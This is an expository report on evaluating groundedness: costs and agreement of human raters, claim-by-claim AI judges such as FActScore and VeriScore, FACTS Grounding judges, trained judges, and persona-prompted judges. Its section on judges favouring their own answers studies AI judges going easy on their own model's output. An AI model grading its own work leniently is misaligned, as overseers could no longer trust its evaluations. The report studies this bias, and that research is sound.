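Crowd workers are quick to recruit. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), where the task was to label opinions in text, each crowd study took at most two days and cost about £0.41 per example, which covered three labels. Students working for course credit took several weeks. Experts spent several hours refining existing labels, but hiring enough of them to label a large dataset from scratch would have been difficult and expensive.

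Crowd work can cost much more than its advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowd workers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The nominal cost was $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded the work of unreliable participants and still had to pay them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

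Two studies report costs for work closer to groundedness. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers took 129 seconds per text to mark errors in texts generated from data, at a cost of about $500 per 1,000 texts. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) describes the trained annotators behind RAGTruth, a dataset of answers with the hallucinated passages marked. They had degrees in subjects such as English or communications and earned $25 an hour through a professional vendor. Two people labelled each response, and their labels were consistent for 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the marked passages. A reward for individual claims depends on locating hallucinations, which was harder to agree on than whether a response contained one.

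*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 crowd workers to repeat text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. The workers agreed with the human coders less than language models did. The models also agreed less with the coders on tasks where the coders disagreed with each other, which suggests that those tasks were difficult for everyone.

Experts are most useful when judging a claim requires knowledge of the subject, but one expert is rarely enough. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a system that writes weather reports, three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral, without knowing which reports a model had written. Experts and AI judges gave opposite verdicts, one "supported" and the other "refuted", on fewer than one claim in ten. Agreement was highest between the majority verdict of the three experts and that of three AI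 judges, so some of the disagreement came from individual habits.

These studies measured different tasks, so their results can't be combined into a ranking, but they do suggest how to divide the work. Screened crowd workers can compare a short claim with a short passage. Trained annotators are a better choice for long answers and for marking where an error occurs. Experts' time is best spent defining groundedness, judging specialist claims and resolving disputes.

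### When raters disagree

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) found very little agreement between two human raters. The study tests whether AI systems can ask good research questions. A system reads astronomy papers published before a cutoff date and proposes questions. Raters read each question with the abstracts of up to eight papers published after the cutoff and chose one of four outcomes: answered, partially addressed, posed by others but still open, or not addressed.

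Seven raters labelled the same 90 questions. Two were human: a professional annotation team (counted as one rater) and a non-expert who had a stake in one of the systems but didn't know which system had written each question. The other five were language models.

| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
| Professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
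| Non-expert and each of the five models | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The models matched the professional team about as well as the non-expert did, but this doesn't show that they had reached human reliability, because the human labels weren't reliable. The newest models had an agreement of 0.60 with each other. A developer who had compared only these two would have thought the labels over three times as reliable as the comparison with humans showed. Models can agree because they share a tendency, and two older models reached 0.71 partly because both hardly ever chose "answered".

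These raters had to decide how much progress a field had made on a question, which is less definite than whether a passage supports a claim. The study also had only two human raters, so 0.17 is not an estimate of how well people agree about support. For groundedness too, though, developers need to know how well people agree with each other before they can interpret an AI judge's agreement with any one of them.

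Mao blames the definitions more than the raters. A question counted as answered if later evidence "substantially" answered it, but raters had no fixed threshold for that. Even on the 31 questions where the professional team was most confident, its kappa with the study's main AI judge was only 0.11. Mao recommends fewer labels, conditions that raters can check, and a minimum kappa between human raters before anyone tests a judge against the labels.

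A similar problem arises when people judge whether evidence supports a claim. For *SimInter* (2026), a system that simulates users of recommendation software, three annotators rated how well evidence supported 105 claims on a four-point scale. With the scale reduced to two categories, each pair agreed on 89% to 93% of claims, but their kappas ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Kappa was low largely because one label dominated, which raises the agreement expected by chance. But one annotator also used "Supported" far less often than the other two. On the full scale, each pair gave at least 97% of claims the same label or labels one step apart, so the annotators mostly agreed about the evidence and differed over how much was enough to support a claim. *SimInter* proposes sharper definitions and a practice round in which annotators compare their decisions.

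Better definitions seem to help raters agree. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), two people labelled 981 paid-task listings for features such as the proof of work that a client demanded. A pilot had exposed gaps in the original codebook, which defines the labels, and the coders had pointed out several of them. With the revised codebook, agreement improved on 12 of 13 features and stayed the same on the other, and the lowest kappa was 0.76. The second round also used new coders, so the revised codebook may not explain all of the improvement. An adjudicator still had to review 873 listings, some because the coders disagreed and others because a coder had flagged them or the labels had changed since the first round.

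When agreement is low, a vague codebook is therefore a good first cause to check, but not the only one. Mao's raters already had decision procedures and worked examples. And no codebook would have helped Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers notice errors in confident prose if they never looked for them. Vague rules and missed errors need different remedies, and developers can often tell which problem they have by asking raters to write down their reasons. If two raters cite the same sentence but reach different verdicts, the rule probably needs work, whereas it may be fine if one of them missed the sentence. The written reasons are also worth keeping because raters' norms can change over the years.

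## AI models as evaluators

An AI judge is fast enough to score every answer in a training run. It can split an answer into claims and check each one against evidence it retrieves, or it can compare the whole answer with a supplied document and give a single verdict. Developers can prompt a general model to do either job or train a model specifically for it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

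*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. It scored facts rather than whole sentences because a sentence can mix true and false material. In ChatGPT's biographies, the average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

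SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, kept this basic method but changed most of the steps:

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | All facts | All facts | Only verifiable claims |
| Make each self-contained | No separate step | Rewrites each claim | Extracts claims with the whole answer in view |
| Retrieve evidence | Wikipedia | Several Google searches per claim | One Google search per claim |
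| Give a verdict | Supported or not | Supported or not, if relevant | Supported or not |
| Combine the verdicts | Precision | Precision and recall | Precision and recall |

Extraction goes wrong when a text contains unverifiable content. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in output from PerplexityAI, a search-based system. Five were opinions, including a critic's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman that the system had copied from Wikipedia. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue that most long answers mix verifiable and unverifiable content, so their extractor skips the unverifiable parts. But if it mistakenly skips an invented fact, that fact is never checked and doesn't lower the score.

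A claim also has to make sense alone. "She published notes on it in 1843" is useless as a search query. FActScore can omit a separate rewriting step because each biography has one subject. With other texts, rewriting claims to replace pronouns can introduce errors. For example, if "it" is replaced with "the Difference Engine", Babbage's earlier machine, instead of "the Analytical Engine", the verifier will reject a claim that the policy never made.

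Retrieval fails when the tool doesn't search the source that contains the evidence. One biography included the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked this as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although the newspaper's page does. SAFE can use the results of one search to write the next query, while VeriScore saves money by searching only once, with the claim itself as the query.

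*FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever in SAFE's procedure and reports very little effect on the outcome. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. But a constant shift doesn't affect correlation. If the only difference were that Wikipedia supported five fewer claims in every answer, the correlation would still be 1. These figures are therefore compatible with the twenty-point drop in precision that Amatya and colleagues found when they switched from the web to Wikipedia.

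A claim can be hard to judge even with the right page. FActScore assumes that whether the evidence supports a claim is not open to debate, and that the evidence never contradicts itself. Wikipedia's coverage of the film *Kick* violated the second assumption, because a table listed one award for its director while the text mentioned several.

When combining verdicts, FActScore gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong birth year costs no more than a wrong minor detail. It also leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer. SAFE and VeriScore also measure recall against a target K and combine it with precision:

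F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has 20 claims and 16 are supported, so precision is 0.8. With K = 32, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. With K = 100, the value *FactAlign* uses, recall falls to 0.16 and F1 to 0.27.

Errors from different steps accumulate. If extraction, rewriting, retrieval and the verdict are each correct for 95% of claims, and their errors are independent, about 81% of claims pass through all four steps correctly. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic version of FActScore, but that is the error in a model's overall score, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. When each claim is rewarded separately, every one of those mistakes produces a wrong reward.

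### What a pipeline costs

According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims. It makes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 Google searches and 23 calls to the verification model. At that rate, 1,000 claims would require about 600 extraction calls, 1,000 searches and 1,000 verification calls, and take a little over an hour if the tool handles one answer at a time. The ten million claims in the example training run would take about 12,000 hours, so developers would have to process many answers in parallel.

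The price depends on the search provider and the model. VeriScore can run on small open models fine-tuned for it or on much larger ones such as GPT-5, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used. Because prices change often, it is safer to budget by the number of calls than by an old dollar figure. For comparison, Min and colleagues paid freelancers $4 per biography in 2023, or roughly $120 per 1,000 facts.

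### One verdict on the whole response

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, supplies the evidence, so no search is needed. Each of its 1,719 tasks contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). A response fails if it contains one ungrounded claim, so the judge has to find a single bad claim in a long text.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* tested seven judge prompts on about 400 human-labelled responses. One prompt asked for a single verdict on the response. Another told the judge to label every sentence, quote the supporting passage and be very strict.

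| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed: single verdict | Ungrounded responses passed: by sentence | Grounded responses failed: single verdict | Grounded responses failed: by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 32% | 1% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 56% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 34% | 7% | 35% |

With the single-verdict prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini passed nearly everything. When the prompt had them check each sentence but didn't require strictness, the results fell between those of the single-verdict prompt and the strict sentence-by-sentence prompt. GPT-4o, for example, passed 53% of ungrounded responses. Checking each sentence and requiring strictness therefore both seem to help, although strictness also causes more false alarms.

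The researchers chose prompts by macro F1, which led them to the strict sentence-level prompt for GPT-4o and Gemini. Overall accuracy would have misled them because most responses were grounded, so a judge that passes everything is usually right. For GPT-4o, accuracy favored the single-verdict prompt, at 85% compared with 81% for the strict one. The benchmark still gives one score per response, but these two judges check individual sentences to reach it.

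The second version, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps the tasks but uses newer judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a revised prompt. They compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses, 68 of them ungrounded. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 but also failed 69 of the 252 grounded responses, so the human raters agreed with only 40% of its decisions to fail a response. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42.

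In some of these disagreements, the raters may have missed an error, as in the *NewsBench* review. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat a failing verdict from a strong recent model as settled, especially when the reward depends on individual verdicts.

FACTS Grounding also separately checks for answers that avoid the request. For example, if a user asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a reply that it is renewable but "has some challenges too" may be grounded, yet unhelpful. The first version disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed that it avoided the request, and these disqualifications lowered final scores by 1% to 5%.

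A judge that checks the whole response in a single reading sees every sentence in context and avoids search errors, so this method suits tasks with a supplied document. Questions without one still need retrieval. In both cases, a judge that must cite evidence for each statement is easier to check than one that only answers "accurate" or "inaccurate".

### Judges trained for the job

A small model can learn to judge about as well as a much larger one. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes FenCE, an eight-billion-parameter judge trained to write a short critique of each claim before labelling it supported, contradictory or unverified.

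Their training data came from public datasets in which people had labelled claims against documents. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote a critique and a label for each example, and the researchers kept them only if the label matched the human one. This left 77.2% of the examples with critiques. The researchers also searched the web, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph for further evidence on the claims, and added new documents to 54.1% of the examples. In the 45 examples they inspected, about 96% of the critiques and 98% of the new documents were accurate. A weakness of filtering by label match is that it can remove hard cases that the larger model got wrong, as well as examples with bad human labels.

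On a benchmark of ten datasets, the original Llama 3 8B had a balanced accuracy of 66.4% (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%). Training on the human labels alone raised it to 71.8%. Adding critiques raised it to 73.7%, and adding the additional documents raised it to 74.7%. GPT-4 scored 75.3%.

Xie and colleagues then used FenCE to train Llama 3 8B to write biographies. When FenCE rejected a claim, they asked Llama, without showing it any documents, whether the claim was true. If Llama answered "unknown", they had it remove the claim. Otherwise they had it correct the claim using the critique. Removing unknown claims was meant to avoid the problem in *FLAME*, where training a model on facts it didn't know made it less accurate. They scored the original and revised answers with FenCE and built preference pairs from them for DPO.

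With 400 training prompts, the share of correct facts rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. Errors per biography fell from 17.2 to 10.8, while correct facts rose from 17.8 to 20.4, so the policy didn't improve by writing less. The best earlier method reached 58.5%, or 60.9% when the researchers gave it FenCE as its judge. The better judge therefore accounts for 2.4 points of the 6.9-point gain over that method, and revising the answers accounts for the other 4.5. The test used evidence from the same three tools as the training, so the gain might be smaller with other evidence.

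*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models, which score answers without writing critiques. It started with about 500,000 search questions and selected 5,000 pairs of answers, 4,000 of them for training. For answerable questions, the preferred answer had to be relevant and supported by the retrieved documents, while the rejected answer either did not address the question or contained unsupported material. For unanswerable questions, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected one attempted an answer.

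These rules favour groundedness over style. The researchers also balanced the pairs across the models that wrote them, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising one model's style. The best RAGferee model, with 24 billion parameters, chose correctly on 75.2% of 2,000 pairs in ContextualJudgeBench, a test of judges that work from supplied documents, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model. The gap was much wider on unanswerable questions, where the same general model preferred the refusal 23.2% of the time and the RAGferee model did so 81.6% of the time. General preference data contain few good refusals, so a reward model trained on such data learns to prefer an attempted answer.

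Researchers can even train a judge without human labels. For *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote four answers to each of 5,500 questions, varying how much the source passage influenced the wording, from normal use to steering away from it. A small judge then learned to extract claims, quote evidence and give verdicts in one pass, earning reward when its scores put the answers in the right order. It chose the more faithful answer in 99.2% of test pairs. But ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap, was right on 90% of the same pairs, so the test is a poor measure of how well the judge catches subtle errors.

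### Whether judges favour their own answers

The first version of FACTS Grounding used three judges from different companies. On average, they rated their own responses 3.23% higher than those of other models, but this might be because their own responses were better.

The detailed scores show how unstable such comparisons are. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all wrote and judged responses. As a judge, GPT-4o gave its own responses the lowest score of the three on the public half of the tasks but the highest on the private half.

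*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing different judges on the same answer. Selvam and Ghosh took questions and source passages from an existing dataset and had a language model change one important fact throughout the passages. In one example, the original passages reported a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games, and the altered ones reported 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each question from the altered passages, so an answer of "35%" contained a known error. All three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

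For each answer, the researchers calculated:

difference = writer's own verdict − average verdict of the other two judges

A verdict counts as 1 if the judge reports an error and 0 if it doesn't. If GPT misses an error in its own answer and both other judges catch it, the difference between its verdict and theirs is −1. A negative average difference would mean that judges are lenient towards answers from their own model.

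Across 275 validated questions, the average for answers with the planted error was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +1.7. The study found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss such errors in their own model's answers, but a small effect is still possible.

The differences for individual models are larger but harder to interpret. Gemini caught planted errors in its own answers 6.0 points more often than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok caught them almost 4 points less often in theirs. Gemini was also the strictest judge of the other models' answers, so this doesn't show that it is especially strict with its own. Averaging over all three models largely removes these differences in strictness.

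On answers that avoided the planted error, judges flagged their own model's work 4.3 points less often than the other judges did, which does suggest leniency. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this gap to their labels, which covered only the planted error, while the judges were looking for any error. They reviewed 25 flags that the labels had counted as false alarms and found that 22 identified another real error.

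That explains why valid flags looked like false alarms, but not the gap, because all three judges read the same answers with the same instructions. If most of the flags are valid, a judge that raises fewer may be missing errors in its own model's work. The review was too small to settle this, so the study is more reassuring about planted contradictions than about errors that arise naturally.

Some methods accept this risk because using one model is convenient. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, had the policy judge its own claims against reference documents during training. A separate model evaluated the results. The share of correct claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, though the policy answered slightly fewer prompts. A policy that judges itself against documents can evidently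 produce a useful reward. It is unknown whether an outside judge would have produced a better one, so a team that can afford a judge from another model family should probably use it.

### Length, position, fluency and memory

ContextualJudgeBench includes pairs in which the better answer is the more concise one. On question-answering pairs of this kind, InternLM-2 7B, a reward model trained on 2.4 million general preference pairs, chose the concise answer only 16.1% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model strongly preferred longer answers. Training on grounded pairs reduced this bias but did not remove it everywhere. The 24-billion-parameter RAGferee model, which was trained this way, scored 76.5% on the same question-answering pairs but only 57.0% on summarisation pairs.

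Position bias affects judges that compare two answers side by side. The same benchmark presents each pair to the judge in both orders and gives credit only if the judge chooses the better answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that guesses scores 25%. Judges that score each answer separately don't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them for a reward signal.

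Fluency is harder to separate from quality, since clear writing can make support easier to find. Selvam and Ghosh review studies in which judges favoured familiar styles in open-ended comparisons. The effect may be weaker when a judge has to check facts against a source. Extracting claims should reduce it further, because the verifier checks each claim without the polished prose around it. Developers can test for the effect by rewriting an answer in plainer or smoother prose without changing its claims, then checking whether the verdict changes.

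A judge may also rely on what it remembers and ignore the source. When Coman and colleagues retrained their reward models without the retrieved documents, the largest model's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 56.9%. Access to the source matters, but the experiment doesn't show whether a judge that has the source always follows it.

Eval-Pair Matrix can't show this either. Its judges saw the original passages, so a judge relying on its memory of the 48% rise in attendance would give the same verdict as one relying on the passage. Showing judges the altered passage instead would separate the two cases. A judge that rejected the altered figure of 35% because it remembered 48% would be judging factuality instead of groundedness. Under the strict FACTS prompt, judges must not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", but only a test of this kind can show whether they comply.

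### What a panel of judges can fix

AI judges can pass the same answers at very different rates. On the public half of the first FACTS Grounding benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 91.4% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 84.9% and GPT-4o passed 82.0%. Averaging the judges' scores makes the final score depend less on any one judge, but the average isn't necessarily more accurate than the best judge's score.

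Suppose 70% of a policy's answers are grounded, but three judges put the figure at 81%, 74% and 73%. Each judge's error combines a shared error of +6 percentage points with an individual error of +5, −2 or −3. The average of their estimates is 76%, because the individual errors cancel out and the shared error remains. Adding more judges with the same shared error won't reduce it.

As with human raters, majority voting on individual claims can't remove mistakes that all the AI judges share. If three judges each wrongly accept 20 of 100 unsupported claims, and 15 of those mistakes are the same for all three, the majority accepts about 16 of the claims. It would accept about 10 if the mistakes were unrelated. Adding more judges that make the same 15 mistakes can't bring the number below 15.

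AI judges may make the same error because they read the same misleading search result, follow the same vague prompt or learned the same misconception from similar training data. Using models from different companies addresses only some of these causes. Giving some judges a different search engine or a differently worded prompt may reduce shared errors more than adding another model to the panel.

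One judge is sometimes enough. For short factual questions with known answers, Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampled three times, with a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4. Both ranked the tested models in the same order, so the researchers kept the single judge. However, comparing a short answer with a known one is easier than finding an unsupported claim in a long response, and a ranking can stay the same even if every score is too high. Before paying for a panel, developers should have several judges label a sample that people have checked carefully, and count the errors that every judge misses.

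## AI judges told to act as a human expert

Giving an AI judge a role is a cheaper way to vary its verdicts than adding models to a panel. The prompt might begin "You are a historian" or "Assume you are a human expert". Users hope the model will then apply that person's standards. According to *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), a survey of role-playing by language models, researchers have given AI evaluators roles such as a critic, a news author and the general public to make their verdicts more like human ones. The training method TruthRL uses a role of this kind in its judge's prompt.

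### What a role can change

A role might change what the judge knows, how strict it is, or which considerations it weighs.

An expert persona can't give an AI judge new information. A model prompted with "You are a historian of computing" has the same training and the same museum label as before. If the label doesn't mention Babbage's sketches of 1837, the role doesn't supply them. A human historian could look them up, and so could a model with a search tool, with or without the role.

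The expert role might lead the model to recall something it learned in training. This could help a judge of factuality but mislead a judge of groundedness, which should rely on the supplied evidence.

Giving a model a role can change how strict it is. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), telling models to act as a "safety monitor" raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to make models answer harmful requests. A judge told to be a strict fact-checker may likewise reject more claims, but some of the additional rejections will be wrong. A developer who counts only the unsupported claims the judge catches could mistake a stricter judge for a more accurate one.

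A role might also change what the AI judge prioritizes. A judge told to act as a historian might focus on what "first program" means, while one told to act as a teacher might give more weight to whether the sentence would mislead a pupil. But the role doesn't determine the answer, because historians disagree about Lovelace and "You are a historian" doesn't specify which of them the model should imitate.

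### Personas based on two experts' theses

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* includes an attempt to give a model the standards of two particular education experts. The experts had labelled 825 remarks by mathematics tutors, choosing from 29 teaching moves, such as giving a hint or giving the answer, or "none" if nothing fitted. They labelled the remarks separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label.

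The researchers based a persona on each expert's doctoral thesis and had GPT-4o label the same remarks under each persona. Its labels matched the experts' consensus on 40.2% of remarks with one persona and 41.3% with the other. The researchers then had the two personas debate the 110 remarks on which they disagreed. After the debates, 21.8% of those remarks had the label the experts had agreed on, and overall accuracy was 41.3%, the same as with the better persona alone.

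The human experts initially disagreed on 336 remarks, about three times as many as their personas did. The theses evidently didn't give the model much of what made the two experts label the remarks differently.

The researchers also started debates from the experts' own conflicting labels on those 336 remarks. Two GPT-4o agents reached the consensus label in 47.6% of cases with the personas and 52.1% without them. The difference of about 15 cases could be chance, but there is no sign here that the personas helped.

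GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled all 825 remarks with each persona and with none. Kappa ranged from about 0.68 to 0.90 between personas on the same model, and from about 0.48 to 0.64 between models using the same persona. Changing the model changed the labels more than changing the persona did, so a panel of several personas on one model may look varied but still share most of that model's errors.

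This experiment is only indirect evidence about groundedness. The models chose from 30 labels to describe what a tutor was doing, whereas a groundedness judge compares a claim with evidence and usually has two or three labels. The study also doesn't report GPT-4o's accuracy without a persona when it labelled alone, so we can't tell from the figures of 40.2% and 41.3% whether the personas helped or hurt.

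### Expert personas and factual accuracy

Researchers have more often tested personas on models that answer questions than on models that judge answers. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used some expert personas that stayed the same throughout a task, such as "an expert in history", and others that a model generated for each question, some as narrow as "an expert in Minoan civilization".

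Accuracy improved or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. For Llama 3.1 70B, moderately specialised roles improved accuracy on 37% of tasks and never significantly reduced it. But for Gemma 2 27B, the narrowest roles reduced accuracy on 22% of tasks and improved it on half as many.

One task is close to groundedness because it tests what a model does when the supplied text conflicts with what it learned in training. Expert roles helped or did no harm on this task in all nine models. But the fixed role, "an expert in applying contextual information", is almost an instruction to use the supplied text, so any benefit from that role might have come from the instruction.

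When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. A developer who gives a "historian" persona a name and a life story therefore takes an unnecessary risk.

Hu and colleagues found that even relevant expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended science questions, expert personas raised the scores that an AI judge gave the answers. The researchers attribute the higher scores to a more structured format that suited the judge, since the persona added no factual knowledge.

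Models may also follow other instructions less well when they have a role. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on the same writing tasks with and without a role. The role made most models' answers more detailed and expert. But every model's compliance with explicit rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Scores for avoiding unsupported specifics, such as invented citations, changed by less than three points in either direction.

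A judge's rubric is a set of instructions, so giving the judge a role could make it apply the rubric less carefully. This is a guess based on writing tasks with instructions such as avoiding commas, and a role may not affect how a judge applies a rubric in the same way.

Ji and colleagues review earlier work and report that personas can have small, variable and hard-to-predict effects on benchmark accuracy. The studies they cite include *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report from the Wharton School. Developers should test the exact prompt they plan to use rather than assume that an expert role will make a judge more accurate.

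### Persona-prompted judges and real experts

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested an AI judge with and without an expert persona. They wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, and had two models answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist.

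The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on the better answer overall and on some more specific questions.

| Question | Dietetics, no persona | Dietetics, expert persona | Mental health, no persona | Mental health, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| More accurate | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clearer | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| More personalised | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

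The overall gain of four points in each field amounts to one prompt out of 25. Each prompt also came with two specific questions, spread over five categories, so each category had only about ten questions per field. The 11-point gain on accuracy in dietetics could therefore come from a single question. Even with the persona, GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other (75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health).

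The researchers also recruited ten lay people for each field. GPT-4 agreed with them more often without the expert persona than with it, which suggests that the persona changed the criteria GPT-4 applied. But with the persona, GPT-4 agreed less with the experts about clarity, so the change didn't always bring it closer to them.

A bigger problem is that the AI judge often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice. The experts' written reasons mentioned misleading claims about carbohydrates and premature diagnoses. The AI judge also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, whereas the experts preferred simple language that a client could follow.

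In *InCA* (2023), which evaluates conversational systems in cars, the researchers gave an AI judge a different persona. They told it to act as an ambassador for a car brand and to be "highly critical of anything that may negatively impact" the brand. In a preliminary experiment, this improved the judge's agreement with an expert on harmful content. The prompt combined a role with a criterion, so the result doesn't show which helped.

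No one appears to have directly tested persona-prompted judges on groundedness. Szymanski and colleagues come closest, but their accuracy questions concern factuality, because the experts relied on professional knowledge rather than a supplied source. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes persona research as mainly concerned with opinions, simulated behaviour, stereotypes and how well models represent demographic groups. In its own experiment, models simulating people's emotional reactions to headlines assigned more negative emotions to Black personas than to White ones, so a role can bring in associations that the developer never intended.

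### Personas or written criteria

Personas are most useful when a standard depends on its audience. The instruction "Judge this as a museum visitor would" quickly suggests that the reader has no specialist knowledge. Using several personas can also reveal that a standard is disputed. If a "museum visitor" accepts the claim that Lovelace wrote the first program and a "historian of computing" rejects it, the developer has found a case that the standard needs to cover. *InCA* presents this range of perspectives, more than agreement with humans, as the main purpose of personas.

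The two personas in the thesis produced little variety, but they shared a profession. A historian and a museum visitor might differ more. Still, the researchers found more variety by using models from different companies, and chose that method to find difficult cases in their main study.

Once a developer knows what a persona is for, the requirement can usually go into the prompt directly:

| Role | A criterion the developer may have in mind |
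|---|---|
| "You are a museum visitor" | Allow simple arithmetic and common knowledge, but no specialist knowledge |
| "You are a careful historian" | Accept "first" only if the evidence rules out earlier cases |
| "You are a strict fact-checker" | If the evidence supports only part of a claim, mark it unsupported |

A historian can object that the second criterion is too strict because sources rarely rule out every earlier case. The developer can then change it to accept a claim that something was "first" when a reliable source states it. The prompt "You are a careful historian" gives the historian much less to correct. If the model associates the wrong standards with a careful historian, the error shows up only in its verdicts.

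The main study in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* shows how much written criteria can matter. Six models labelled another 4,032 tutor remarks without personas. With the experts' first codebook, their combined labels matched the consensus 53.4% of the time. The two experts then each labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained their choices, taking just under three hours on average. A language model rewrote the codebook from those explanations, and the combined labels then matched the consensus 64.9% of the time.

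The study didn't compare the new codebook with a persona, and the experts contributed more than three hours of work, since they had already spent months on the labels. Written criteria also don't all work equally well, as the codebook that the experts had revised by hand over six months reached only 57.8%. But the gain came from the experts' decisions about difficult cases, and a job title in a prompt can't supply those decisions.

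Written criteria will never cover every case, and an expert role might help a judge with the rest. Developers can test this by running the same model on the same claims with four prompts: a plain request, the role alone, the criteria alone, and both together. A fifth prompt could combine the criteria with an irrelevant role, to check whether any benefit comes from the expertise or just from the added text. The expert role is worth keeping only if it improves agreement with human labels beyond what the criteria achieve alone.

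### Verdicts that look human

An expert persona can make people mistake a model's verdict for a human's. If a developer reports that "the historian judge approved 92% of claims", a colleague could easily conclude that a historian had read the claims or helped to write the standard, when the judge was only a model prompted to act as a historian. Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas may lead users to overestimate how reliable a model is.

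The risk grows when one model plays several experts, because their agreement looks like a professional consensus. The two thesis personas disagreed on about 13% of the tutor remarks, while the experts themselves disagreed on 41%. A developer who saw only the personas' ratings might never have asked a person to review most of the remarks on which the experts disagreed.

A better report would name the model, include its prompt and state which people, if any, had checked its verdicts. A description such as "GPT-5 with a historian prompt; no historian reviewed these labels" is less impressive, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for expert approval.

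## Judging text about the past and text written as if in the past

A modern account of the past can draw on every source that survives and on everything scholars have worked out since. A text written as if in 1913 needs period fit, which includes sharing the mistakes of the time. The same statement can therefore be right for one task and wrong for the other:

| Statement | In a modern account | In a text written as if at a past date |
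|---|---|---|
| Alsace is part of Germany | Wrong | Fits 1913 |
| Sunrise on the Moon is richly coloured | Wrong | Fits 1913 |
| Ferrite rod antennas are compact | Right | Doesn't fit 1924 |
| Philip V was Duke of Anjou before he became king of Spain | Right | Fits 1897 |

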